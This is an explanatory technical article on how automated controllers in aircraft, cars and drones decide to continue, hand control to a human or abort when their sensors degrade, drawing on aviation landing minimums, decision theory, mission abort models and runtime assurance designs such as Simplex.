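# When automated controllers should defer or abort because their sensors are degraded

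## What it means to continue, defer or abort when sensors degrade

An automated controller turns sensor data into steering, thrust, braking or movement commands. Autopilots, self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots all contain one. When fog, glare, ice or broken parts make the sensor data unreliable, the controller can continue, perhaps more slowly. It can also defer, which means passing a decision or full control to a human. Or it can abort, which means giving up the task and carrying out a fallback, a simpler action that its designers prepared in advance, such as stopping or climbing away. Aviation has had written rules for this choice for decades, while road regulators are still drafting theirs.

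Two stages of software process sensor data. Perception software takes raw readings from cameras, radar, satellite navigation receivers and airspeed probes and estimates the surroundings, for instance that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead or that the aircraft is slightly left of the runway's centreline. Control software then chooses a command based on that estimate. In a "learned" controller, a trained model does part of this work. The control stage usually receives only the estimate, so it can't correct for errors in perception. If mud on the lens leads the perception software to report an empty road, the car drives as if the road were empty. Designers therefore often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the controller and its inputs are still reliable.

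### How sensor data goes wrong

"Degraded input" covers several different troubles.

- Missing data: a camera loses power and sends no image.
- Noisy data: strong reflections off a wet runway make a camera's estimate of its position jump about from frame to frame.
- A blocked view: water droplets on the lens hide part of the scene.
- Frozen data: a software fault repeats the same distance reading while the car ahead is braking.
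- Wrong but plausible data: a knock leaves a camera slightly out of line, and every lane marking seems to lie half a metre too far left.
- Out-of-distribution input: the sensor works perfectly, but the scene differs so much from the training data that the model's output is unreliable. A lorry lying on its side might do this to a model that has only ever seen lorries upright.

How dangerous a fault is depends heavily on whether anyone knows about it. A dead camera is easy to detect. A system can detect a frozen reading if its designers included a check that the value keeps changing, although a parked car's readings hardly change either. Detecting a plausible but wrong value generally requires comparing it with a second, independent source. Hardware self-tests don't detect unfamiliar scenes.

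Aviation engineers quantify this difference. An interruption of guidance is a loss of continuity, and misleading guidance that sets off no alert is a loss of integrity. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* (Thys, Macabiau and colleagues) works through the standard risk budget for a precision approach, the guided final descent to a runway. The budget starts from an acceptable 1 in 100 million chance of losing the aircraft per approach. Assuming about ten incidents for every catastrophic accident, it allows a 1 in 10 million chance of an incident, split equally between the two kinds of failure. It then credits pilots with cutting the risk from lost guidance by a factor of 2,000, because in the last seconds they can often land by eye, but the risk from misleading guidance by a factor of only seven, because they may well follow it. The navigation system is therefore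 allowed to lose guidance about once in 10,000 approaches, but to mislead the crew without an alert only about once in 2.9 million.

This difference of nearly 300 times comes entirely from what the humans can do with the warning. The factor of 2,000 applies to trained pilots near a runway they can probably see, so it can't be assumed for a passenger asleep in a car.

A monitor can fail to flag real degradation, which is a missed detection, or flag degradation that is absent or harmless, which is a false alarm. Making a given monitor more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and these add up quickly because monitors check so often. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 10,000 will raise one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes, or roughly five times a week in a car driven two hours a day. If every alarm means a stop on the hard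 shoulder, that car is close to unusable. In the approach budget, too, Thys and colleagues attribute most alarm-driven losses of guidance to false alarms.

Adding a camera can bridge a gap when jamming blocks satellite navigation, but it also introduces new errors, and mixing its data into the main position estimate exposes that estimate to the camera's faults. Thys and colleagues address this by running two separate estimates, one with satellite data and one with vision, and switching to the second only when the satellite service is formally declared unavailable. They also assume that weather will blind the cameras on one approach in 20.

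### The options, and why stopping is not always safe

A controller can reasonably continue unchanged when the task doesn't need the lost sensor, as with a dirty reversing camera on a car driving forwards, or when other sensors provide the same information.

A controller with degraded sensors can continue at lower speed or with less authority instead of deferring or aborting. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter, so its sensors don't need to detect obstacles as far ahead. Less authority means tighter limits on the controller's commands, such as a cap on how steeply an aircraft may bank.

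Deferring to a human on board works only if that human is awake and attentive, and if the takeover time, from the request until the human acts on the controls, is shorter than the time left. A remote human must also usually rely on the vehicle's own cameras and a radio link that can drop out. Remote help is therefore better suited to an unusual scene that the cameras show clearly than to a lens covered in snow.

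A car's design determines which of these options it has. The engineering body SAE International (2018) sorts driving automation into levels by the roles that the user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle are meant to play. At level 3 the system drives but a human must take over on request, while at level 4 the system must reach safety by itself. A UN vehicle forum approved global rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and they draw a similar distinction. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, only some features need a "fallback user", and if that user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

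Each automated driving feature also has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, light and speed, that its makers designed it for. In its safety guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then hands back control or reaches a safe state. Fog can take a car out of its domain while every sensor is working, and a radar can fail while the car is still well inside it.

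For cars, the safe state is called the "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a British standards definition, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot be completed. An earlier version from the same year described a state in which the likelihood of collision is "minimised". The newer wording is weaker, which seems wise, because how safe it is to stop depends on where the car stops.

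An automated car that stops in a car park loses a few minutes. If it stops in a motorway lane, it becomes a stationary object in front of traffic moving at 110 km/h, and if fog degraded its sensors, the fog also hides it from the drivers behind. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so it has to keep flying with its remaining sensors until it reaches a runway. Its fallback needs height, fuel and working instruments, so the crew must choose it while it can still succeed. Control theorists call the states from which a fallback can still succeed the recoverable set.

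Suppose a car on a motorway hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane. That may be the best it can do, and SAE's definition would accept it as a minimal risk condition. A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates this "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which is what a fully working system could have reached in the same vehicle on the same road. Here the expected condition is the shoulder, and the system has failed to reach it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two conditions are the same, since no system could have moved the car.

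Without a distinction like this, any car that reliably stops somewhere would count as level 4, and level 3 would disappear. The Stanford piece acknowledges that the proposal has a drawback, because someone must decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the vehicle.

The UN texts have not settled where a vehicle should stop. The proposed guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states, but prescribes none of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE observed in April 2026 that the regulation would not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe location and did not define such a stop. Regulation No. 185, one of the two parallel legal instruments, is also still pending.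 It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

### A worked policy: the decision altitude

Aviation's best-known answer to when to continue, defer or abort comes from landing in poor visibility. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot controls and navigates the aircraft largely by looking outside, and must stay in weather that allows it. Under instrument flight rules, the pilot can fly by the cockpit instruments alone, which takes extra training and a separate qualification. *The Application of Flexible Areas of Interest to Pilot Mobile Eye Tracking* (Gomolka, Kordos and Zeslawska, 2020) explains that this qualification permits flight in visibility below 5 km and under cloud that hides the ground. When a flight under visual rules continues into weather that requires instruments, the industry calls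 it "VFR into IMC" (instrument meteorological conditions).

A pilot flying on instruments normally still has to see something of the runway before landing. Radio beams from an instrument landing system guide the aircraft down to a decision altitude. The *Manual of All-Weather Operations* (2024), from the UN's aviation agency ICAO, defines this as the altitude at which the pilot must begin a missed approach, or go-around, unless the required visual reference is established. To establish it, the pilot must have had the required cues in view long enough to judge the aircraft's position and how it is changing.

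The American regulation *Takeoff and landing under IFR* (eCFR) lists ten visual cues, including the approach lights, the runway threshold and the runway lights, and at least one must be "distinctly visible and identifiable". The flight visibility must also meet the published minimum, and the aircraft must be in a position to land with normal manoeuvres. If any of these conditions stops being met between the decision altitude and touchdown, the pilot must go around immediately.

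Four features make the policy work when pilots follow it. The trigger is observable, because the pilot looks for particular lights and markings instead of estimating how thick the fog is. The decision point is fixed before the descent begins, so nobody can gradually postpone it. The fallback is rehearsed, since pilots train for go-arounds and the approach chart already shows the path to climb. Finally, the default is to abort. A rule of "continue unless you see danger" would fail in fog, which hides the danger along with the runway.

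An earlier check, the approach ban point, uses reported weather. Under ICAO's definition, a pilot may not continue below 1,000 feet above the aerodrome, or into the final approach segment, unless the reported visibility meets the minimum.

The minimums depend on the category of approach. The table gives the lowest standard values from the European regulator EASA's *All Weather Operations implementation Manual* (2024) and from the FAA, its American counterpart. Runway visual range is roughly how far along the runway a pilot on the centreline can see its markings or lights. Decision height marks the same point as decision altitude, but is measured from the runway instead of from sea level.

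| Category | Lowest decision height | Visual range, Europe | Visual range, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (basic) | 200 ft | 550 m | 2,400 ft (730 m), or 1,800 ft (550 m) with extra runway lighting |
| II | 100 ft | 300 m | 1,200 ft (370 m) |
| III, at its lowest | none | 75 m | 150 ft (46 m) in subcategory IIIb, no minimum in IIIc |

At the basic minimum of 200 feet and a visual range of 550 metres, the pilot will probably see approach lights but no runway, because an aircraft on a typical three-degree descent is still about 870 metres short of the threshold. Under the American rule, the pilot may descend to 100 feet, about 290 metres from the threshold, on the approach lights alone, but no lower unless certain red lights are also in view.

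In Category III landings with no decision height, pilots need no visual cue before touchdown and rely on the automatic landing system instead, so how that system behaves when part of it fails is critical. EASA calls a system fail-passive if a failure leaves the aircraft steady but the landing incomplete, so that a human has to take over. Such systems may not be used with a decision height below 50 feet. A fail-operational system can finish the landing with its remaining parts.

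For fail-operational systems, ICAO defines an "alert height". If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew goes around. If it fails below, they can let the landing continue, because the system can still complete it and a go-around close to the ground carries its own risks. So at a height set in advance, the default changes from aborting to continuing.

Road vehicles have no agreed counterpart to that trigger. ISO's (2024) standard on minimal risk manoeuvres classifies the ways an automated car can bring itself to a stop, but does not cover how the car should detect a failure or when it should start the manoeuvre. ISO says it left these out because too many different cases can call for a manoeuvre, and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them.

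## Decision theory: when continuing, deferring or aborting costs least

Decision theorists choose between continuing, deferring and aborting by comparing their expected costs. For each option, they multiply the cost of each bad outcome by its probability, add any certain costs, and pick the option with the lowest total. The probabilities are hard to estimate when sensors are degraded, because the controller has to rely on data from those same sensors, which may be wrong.

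### When to decline to answer

The basic rule comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, declining costs A, and the program's best guess is wrong with probability p. Answering then costs p × E on average, so declining has the lower average cost whenever p is greater than A/E.

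Textbooks usually set the cost of an error to 1 and write c for the cost of declining, so the program answers only when its probability of being correct is above 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it labels an object a pedestrian if the probability is above 0.8, labels it something else if the probability is below 0.2, and declines in between. The label is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the program doesn't need exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold each one falls on.

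The cost of declining, c, can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which c depends on the input. Vehicles need this version because the cost of stopping depends on where they stop.

Chow also worked out how many errors each extra refusal prevents. Making the program slightly more cautious adds only borderline cases to the refusals, and the program's answer in a borderline case is wrong with a probability equal to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, another 100 refusals therefore prevent about one error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper, describes this relation as the slope of a curve that plots errors against refusals. A fleet operator can also work backwards from a setting to the trade-off it implies. If a stricter setting causes 100 more stops and prevents one crash, choosing it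 means treating a crash as at least as bad as 100 stops.

### When to hand the decision to a human

Chow's program incurs a fixed penalty for declining. When a controller defers to a human, the penalty depends on how well that human does. Madras and colleagues studied this problem in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that when all mistakes are equally serious, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on that particular input.

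Whether the driver is more likely than the model to be right is a different test from whether the model is unsure, as two invented cases show. In thick fog, the model has a 70% chance of being right and the driver has 60%. On a clear day with a slightly bent camera mount, the model has a 95% chance and the driver, who looks through the windscreen, has 99%. A program that hands over whenever it is less than 90% sure would wrongly hand over the first case and wrongly keep the second.

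The driver does better in the second case because they have information the model lacks. Mozannar and Sontag allow for such side information, and it is a large part of why a human helps when sensors fail. A remote operator who watches the vehicle's own camera feed has much less side information.

Deferring may also have drawbacks, such as a few seconds' delay or taking up some of a person's attention. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for these drawbacks to each expert's expected error and picks the expert with the lowest total.

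Training a model together with its deferral rule can work better than training the model first, estimating how reliable the model and the human each are, and letting the more reliable one decide. The second approach works with perfect estimates and a model that can fit any pattern, but Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which it fails. The data fall into two groups, and the human is perfect on the larger one, which is too complex for a simple model. Training the model alone to fit both groups leaves it fitting neither, whereas training it with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

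It is risky for engineers to let a vehicle's perception model neglect snow because they expect a human to handle it. If the human doesn't respond in a snowstorm, the car must rely on a model that never learned to handle snow. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, where the program can wait for an answer.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real vehicle. Harm costs 1,000. Aborting costs 5 in delay and inconvenience and carries a 0.001 chance of harm. Deferring costs 1, and its chance of harm is 0.002 if the human responds in time and 0.02 if not.

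| Option | Certain cost | Chance of harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | p | 1,000 × p |
| Abort | 5 | 0.001 | 6 |
| Defer, every request answered in time | 1 | 0.002 | 3 |
| Defer, 30% not answered in time | 1 | 0.0074 | 8.4 |

If the only choice is between continuing and aborting, the controller should abort once p exceeds 0.006. This is Chow's rule with the risk of the fallback added. At that threshold, 1,000 extra aborts prevent six harms and cause one. Preventing a net five harms saves 5,000, which equals the cost of the 1,000 aborts.

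If a human always responds in time, deferring costs 3, which is less than aborting and, once p exceeds 0.003, less than continuing. But if 30% of requests go unanswered in time, the average chance of harm rises to 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0074, deferring costs 8.4, and aborting costs less. Deferring and aborting cost the same when one request in six goes unanswered. Whether a real system exceeds that rate depends on drivers' takeover times and the workload of remote staff.

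The result is just as sensitive to the danger of the fallback. If the car can only stop in a live motorway lane, the chance of harm from aborting might be 0.01 instead of 0.001, and aborting would cost 15. Deferring would then cost least even with 30% of requests unanswered, unless the chance of harm from continuing was below 0.0084, in which case continuing would cost least.

### Waiting for a better view

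A controller usually has to choose more than once whether to continue, defer or abort. If it waits, fog may clear or a second sensor may resolve the uncertainty, but meanwhile a car gets closer to an obstacle or an aircraft burns fuel.

Suppose the controller in the example can wait ten seconds before deciding. Waiting carries a 0.001 chance of harm, which adds 1 to the expected cost. Half the time, the view clears and the trip continues safely. The other half, the controller aborts with less room, and this late abort has a 0.004 chance of harm and an expected cost of 9. The expected cost of waiting is therefore about 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, slightly less than the 6 for aborting at once. If the late abort carried a 0.008 chance of harm, its expected cost would be 13 and the expected cost of waiting would be about 7.5, so the controller should abort immediately.

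Deciding whether to stop now or wait is an optimal stopping problem. Mathematicians solve it by working backwards from the last possible moment, finding the best action there, then the best action one step earlier given what would follow, and so on back to the present. At each step, the controller stops if stopping has a lower expected loss than waiting one more step and then choosing the best action. A pilot's decision altitude is a simple stopping rule.

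### Mission abort policies

Reliability engineers have studied the same problem for drones, submarines and spacecraft under the name "mission abort policy". *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) traces the field to Myers in 2009, who based the decision on the number of failed components. Later models use the number of shocks, or damaging external events; *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018) is an early example. In *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026), a component aborts after a set number of shocks, but only if it is still within a set time from the start.

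Most of these models assume that the system detects every shock and raises no false alarms. *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2025) allows for both kinds of error. *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) combines several unreliable detectors by threshold voting.

Sun and colleagues don't count events. They model a system that is healthy, defective or failed. Failure is obvious when it happens, but the controller can only infer a defect from imperfect warning signals. After each signal it updates the probability of a defect by Bayes' rule and compares two costs:

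- Aborting costs the value of the mission, plus the value of the craft times the chance that it fails on the way home.
- Continuing to the end costs the value of both, times the chance that the craft fails before it has finished and returned.

The model also includes the option of aborting later, which can only reduce the expected loss from continuing. So if the mission and the craft are valued equally, aborting can be the better choice only when continuing to the end would more likely than not lose the craft. In the worked example the threshold was 0.006, because harm was weighted 200 times as heavily as an abandoned trip. The threshold depends on these relative values, so one set for one field can't simply be applied in another.

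The best policy has up to three stages. Early in the mission, the controller should abort whenever the probability of a defect exceeds a threshold. In the middle, it should abort only if the probability lies between two limits, and near the end it should never abort. Above the upper limit in the middle stage, the controller continues even though a defect is almost certain, because the craft would probably fail on the way home too, so aborting would give up the mission without saving the craft.

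The case for continuing in the last stage assumes that little danger remains, which isn't always true. A drone that has nearly finished inspecting a power line will soon fly home anyway, so aborting reduces its exposure only slightly. But in a landing in fog, the danger is concentrated at the end.

Sun and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on a drone that inspects power lines 8 km from its base. The outbound flight and inspection take 160 minutes, the controller decides once a minute, and flying home after an abort takes up to 25 minutes. The monitor compares the drone's measured speeds and turning rates with the intended ones and shows a red or green light. It is poor at detecting defects, showing red 26.3% of the time when the drone is healthy and green 10.1% of the time when it is defective. The researchers also made failures far more common than in reality so that the simulation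 would include enough of them.

Over 10,000 simulated missions, their policy lost the drone 18.8% of the time and completed 68.1% of missions. A simpler rule, which aborts after a set number of red lights within a set number of minutes, lost 19.8% and completed 66.8%, and its total cost was 4.9% higher. The cost gap grew to 15.8% when there were two kinds of defect, one that destroys the drone quickly and one that takes hours. These gains are probably optimistic, since the policy was given the exact probabilities used to simulate the failures. If an operator has only rough estimates and defects behave alike, the simpler rule looks like a reasonable choice.

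The quality of the monitor mattered surprisingly little. Raising either the false alarm rate or the missed detection rate from 5% to 30% increased the policy's cost by only about 2%, because the controller pools many readings. With the rates above, one red light multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.899/0.263, or about 3.4. If the probability of a defect starts at 1%, one red light raises it to about 3%, three in a row to 29% and five to 82%.

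That calculation treats every reading as independent evidence, but readings from a degraded sensor often aren't independent. If ice on a probe turns the light red, the light will stay red, and five red readings then provide no more evidence than one. A signal stuck on green is worse, because each repeat raises the controller's confidence that nothing is wrong. Sun and colleagues varied the monitor's error rates but always gave the policy the correct rates, and they leave uncertainty about those rates to future work.

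### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

So far we have taken the probabilities as given, but a learned controller has to learn them. Most learning theory assumes that a learner can try everything and recover from its mistakes, whereas a car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Researchers at Berkeley have therefore studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do instead of trying every action itself.

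The first result, from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), was a proof that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn which is safe from the mentor's answers in other sections. An agent that seldom asks therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over a long run these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

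The agent can do better under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The second, called local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between the two. Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero as the run gets longer.

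*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also perform well, in settings where an action can permanently rule out later options. The agent works out what it would do by default, then searches its record for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record. Otherwise it takes the default action, though it still asks occasionally at random to improve its default behaviour.

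The guarantee is weak for anything as complicated as driving. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, one number per situation gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps, while ten numbers give about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting the agent with existing data, instead of no knowledge, could reduce the questions considerably.

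*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a harder but more practical case, in which the agent must judge when to hand control to an expert it had no contact with during training.

With degraded sensors, the more serious limitation is how the agent recognises unfamiliar situations. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes its situation fully and measures distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. A camera frozen on an image of an empty road breaks both assumptions. The image closely matches thousands in the record, so the agent doesn't ask for help. The method therefore protects much less against wrong data that look familiar than against unfamiliar scenes that the sensors capture accurately.

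### Which assumptions fail first

All these methods need trustworthy probabilities, known costs and, if they defer, a competent human who is available. Degraded sensors break the probabilities first.

If a model is calibrated, about 1% of the answers to which it assigns a 1% chance of error are wrong. Calibration holds for a particular population of inputs, so engineers who check it in clear weather learn little about whether it holds in fog, and nothing about whether it holds with a bent camera mount. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

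It would be enough to know whether the chance of harm is above or below the threshold, but when the harm is very severe, the threshold is tiny and hard to test against. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm in a certain kind of fog is below 0.006, a tester needs about 500 runs in that fog with no harm.

One remedy is to estimate the probability that the sensors are wrong separately. Suppose, for illustration, that continuing carries a 0.001 chance of harm if the camera is sound and a 0.2 chance if it is misleading. With the earlier costs, aborting is better than continuing once the probability of a misleading camera exceeds about 2.5%, and deferring to a human who always responds is better than continuing once it exceeds about 1%. The perception model's confidence can't be used as this probability because the model computes it from the same camera. The estimate has to come from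 a runtime monitor with an independent source of information.

The assumption about the human can also fail, often for the same reason. Fog hides the road from the driver as well as from the camera, so the 0.002 in the example would rise just when the controller defers. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most work on deferral treats the expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and bias change it. Their method predicts reliability from the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, but a driver who takes over twice a month leaves almost no such record. In tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, the method adapted better than earlier ones.

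*Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual paper by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), includes the human's workload in setting alarm thresholds, along with missed detections, false alarms and delay. It proposes responding by first restricting what the system may do, then switching to a conservative policy and, if the risk stays high, requiring a human to authorise each commitment. The last step could suit a supply chain, where an order can wait for approval, but is unlikely to suit a car at motorway speed.

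Degraded sensors affect the costs least, since a broken camera doesn't change how bad a crash is. But designers have to choose the cost of harm, and their choice can determine which action is best. In the worked example, deferring has a lower expected cost than aborting when harm costs 1,000 and the human always responds. But aborting carries half the risk of harm that deferring does, so it has the lower expected cost when harm costs more than 4,000, even if the human always responds.

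## Control theory: keeping a fallback that works without the failed sensor

The 0.001 chance of harm from aborting in the worked example above assumes that the fallback still works when the controller switches to it. A car that can only find the hard shoulder with its camera cannot pull over safely once the camera fails, and a drone whose fallback is to land has nowhere safe to land when it is above a busy road. Control theorists therefore design the fallback together with the normal controller, and limit what the normal controller may do so that the fallback stays available.

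### The Simplex design

Most of this work builds on the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance. It has four parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller that engineers trust, a runtime monitor, and a switch that sends one controller's commands to the vehicle. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It suits learned controllers because the safety proof doesn't have to cover the neural network, only the other three parts, which can be small.

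The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the flight path clears the terrain.

Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about a fallback controller before using it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes two approaches. One is to verify the controller thoroughly in advance. The other assumes nothing about the controller, but computes its path during operation, checks that the path is safe, and keeps the latest path that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such checks can replace advance verification. In one of their case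 studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch, which control theorists define using three sets of states, each inside the one before. For example, a car might be approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second.

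- The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. Here that means any gap above zero.
- The recoverable set, where the fallback can still succeed, requires a gap of more than 40 m, because that is the braking distance from 20 m/s.
- The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor stays quiet. If detection and switching take one second, the car travels 20 m before it brakes, so the monitor must act by the time the gap shrinks to 60 m.

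A monitor that waits until the car reaches the edge of the safe set will not raise an alarm until the car hits the obstacle. With 10 m to go, the car is still in the safe set because it hasn't hit anything, but even under full braking it would hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s. It has already left the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which it can still avoid a collision. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile phone networks, calls confusing the two sets a common error in applied work. *Certified Control* (2021) places the Simplex switch at the boundary of the recoverable set, which is early enough only if switching takes no time.

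The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as on the vehicle. On a wet road that halves the braking, the same car needs 80 m to stop. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots, makes the more general point that a different recovery controller, deadline or cost can change which states are recoverable, so a monitor has to be judged together with the action it triggers.

In tests on simulated robot arms, recovery was less likely to succeed when the alarm came late. The recovery method in *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) saved 73.3% of disturbed tasks when it started on time, 65.8% when it started 10 simulation steps late and 58.3% when it started 40 steps late. The decline wasn't perfectly smooth, since the success rate was slightly higher with a 30-step delay than with a 20-step delay.

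### The time budget

When a camera fails, the car can no longer measure the gap. It has to stop within the stretch of road that it last saw to be clear, assuming that nothing has moved into it. If that stretch is d metres long, the delay before braking is t seconds and the braking is a m/s², the speed v must satisfy

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d.

The table applies this to a car that can see 60 m.

| Delay before braking | Braking | Highest speed | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance |
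|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s, automatic fallback | 5 m/s² | 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m |
| 5 s, handover to a human | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s | 50 m | 10 m |
| 1 s, automatic fallback, wet road | 2.5 m/s² | 15 m/s | 15 m | 45 m |

Relying on a human who needs five seconds therefore halves the permitted speed, a larger reduction than a wet road causes. But a car designed to hand over can slow down while it waits. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² after the first second, and the human brakes at 5 m/s² after five seconds, the limit rises from 10 m/s to about 14 m/s.

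Reducing false alarms also uses up time available for the fallback. Suppose a monitor waits for ten bad camera frames in a row before raising an alarm. At 20 frames a second, that adds half a second, and the speed limit with an automatic fallback drops from 20 m/s to about 18 m/s.

### What the aviation standard asks

Drone makers have a published standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It extends the Simplex design with an "input manager" that checks sensor data before the monitor and the fallback use them. The input manager must test whether independently measured values agree with each other, given how the aircraft is known to behave, as well as whether each value is in range. A range check alone would miss a compass heading that is 30 degrees wrong, because the heading is still between 0 and 360.

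The standard's mandatory requirements include the following:

- The designer must quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and deal with its effects.
- The designer must work out the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can respond to it, and the system may be used only where both hold. If the monitor works day and night but the fallback only by day, the system may fly only by day.
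- The fallback may use only data that the input manager has passed.
- The design must detect and handle failures in the safety components themselves.

ASTM also recommends that designers set the alarm threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent frequent switching back and forth, but it leaves the numbers to them. It also allows the fallback to be a human, in which case the delay the designer must quantify includes the human's takeover time.

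### Planning a fallback that needs no camera

Al-Eryani points out that Simplex proofs generally assume the monitor knows the vehicle's true state, or at least that its errors are random and follow known statistics. A camera in heavy rain can violate both assumptions. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller for this case in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new position.

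The method first separates the measurements the vehicle still has without the camera from those it loses. A drone whose vision fails might lose its position but still get its speed and tilt from internal sensors. The fallback can use only the remaining measurements, and the proof assumes that they stay accurate.

The designer next identifies a recovery set, the states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely without the camera. For a delivery drone, this could be standing still on the ground in a field. A landed drone doesn't need to see obstacles, so it doesn't matter how badly its vision has failed. The recovery set is narrower than the recoverable set, which also includes every state from which the drone can still land in the field.

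The designer also chooses how large a perception error the controller must tolerate in normal operation. With a larger tolerance, the controller uses the fallback less often but has to drive more cautiously all the time.

At every step the controller makes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task, and the fallback plan leads to the recovery set using only the measurements that would remain if the sensor failed. The fallback plan has to work for every disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and every perception error within the chosen limits. Both plans must start with the same action, so that the vehicle is still on its fallback plan after taking it. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the controller follows the rest of that plan and doesn't have to work out a new one after the camera has failed.

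The constraint sometimes slows the vehicle or makes it take a longer route. Sinha and colleagues prove that with it, the vehicle stays within its safety limits if a fallback plan existed at the start and the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first excessive perception error.

### Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

The second condition depends on the monitor. Many monitors give each camera image an anomaly score, which is higher for stranger images, but someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction is one way to set that threshold, by ranking past scores.

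Suppose an engineer has 99 scores from normal operation and will accept a 5% false alarm rate. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If a new normal score comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance of happening.

This works for any distribution of scores and any detector, however poor. But the guarantee covers only false alarms. If the scores were random numbers unrelated to the camera, the threshold would still give 5% false alarms, and it would miss 95% of the real failures.

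Missed detections matter more for safety, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate on failures instead. With 99 scores recorded when perception failed, the threshold for a 5% miss rate is the 5th smallest score, and any score above it sets off the alarm. A new failure is missed only if its score is among the lowest five when ranked with the other 99. Their published bound is one percentage point looser in this case.

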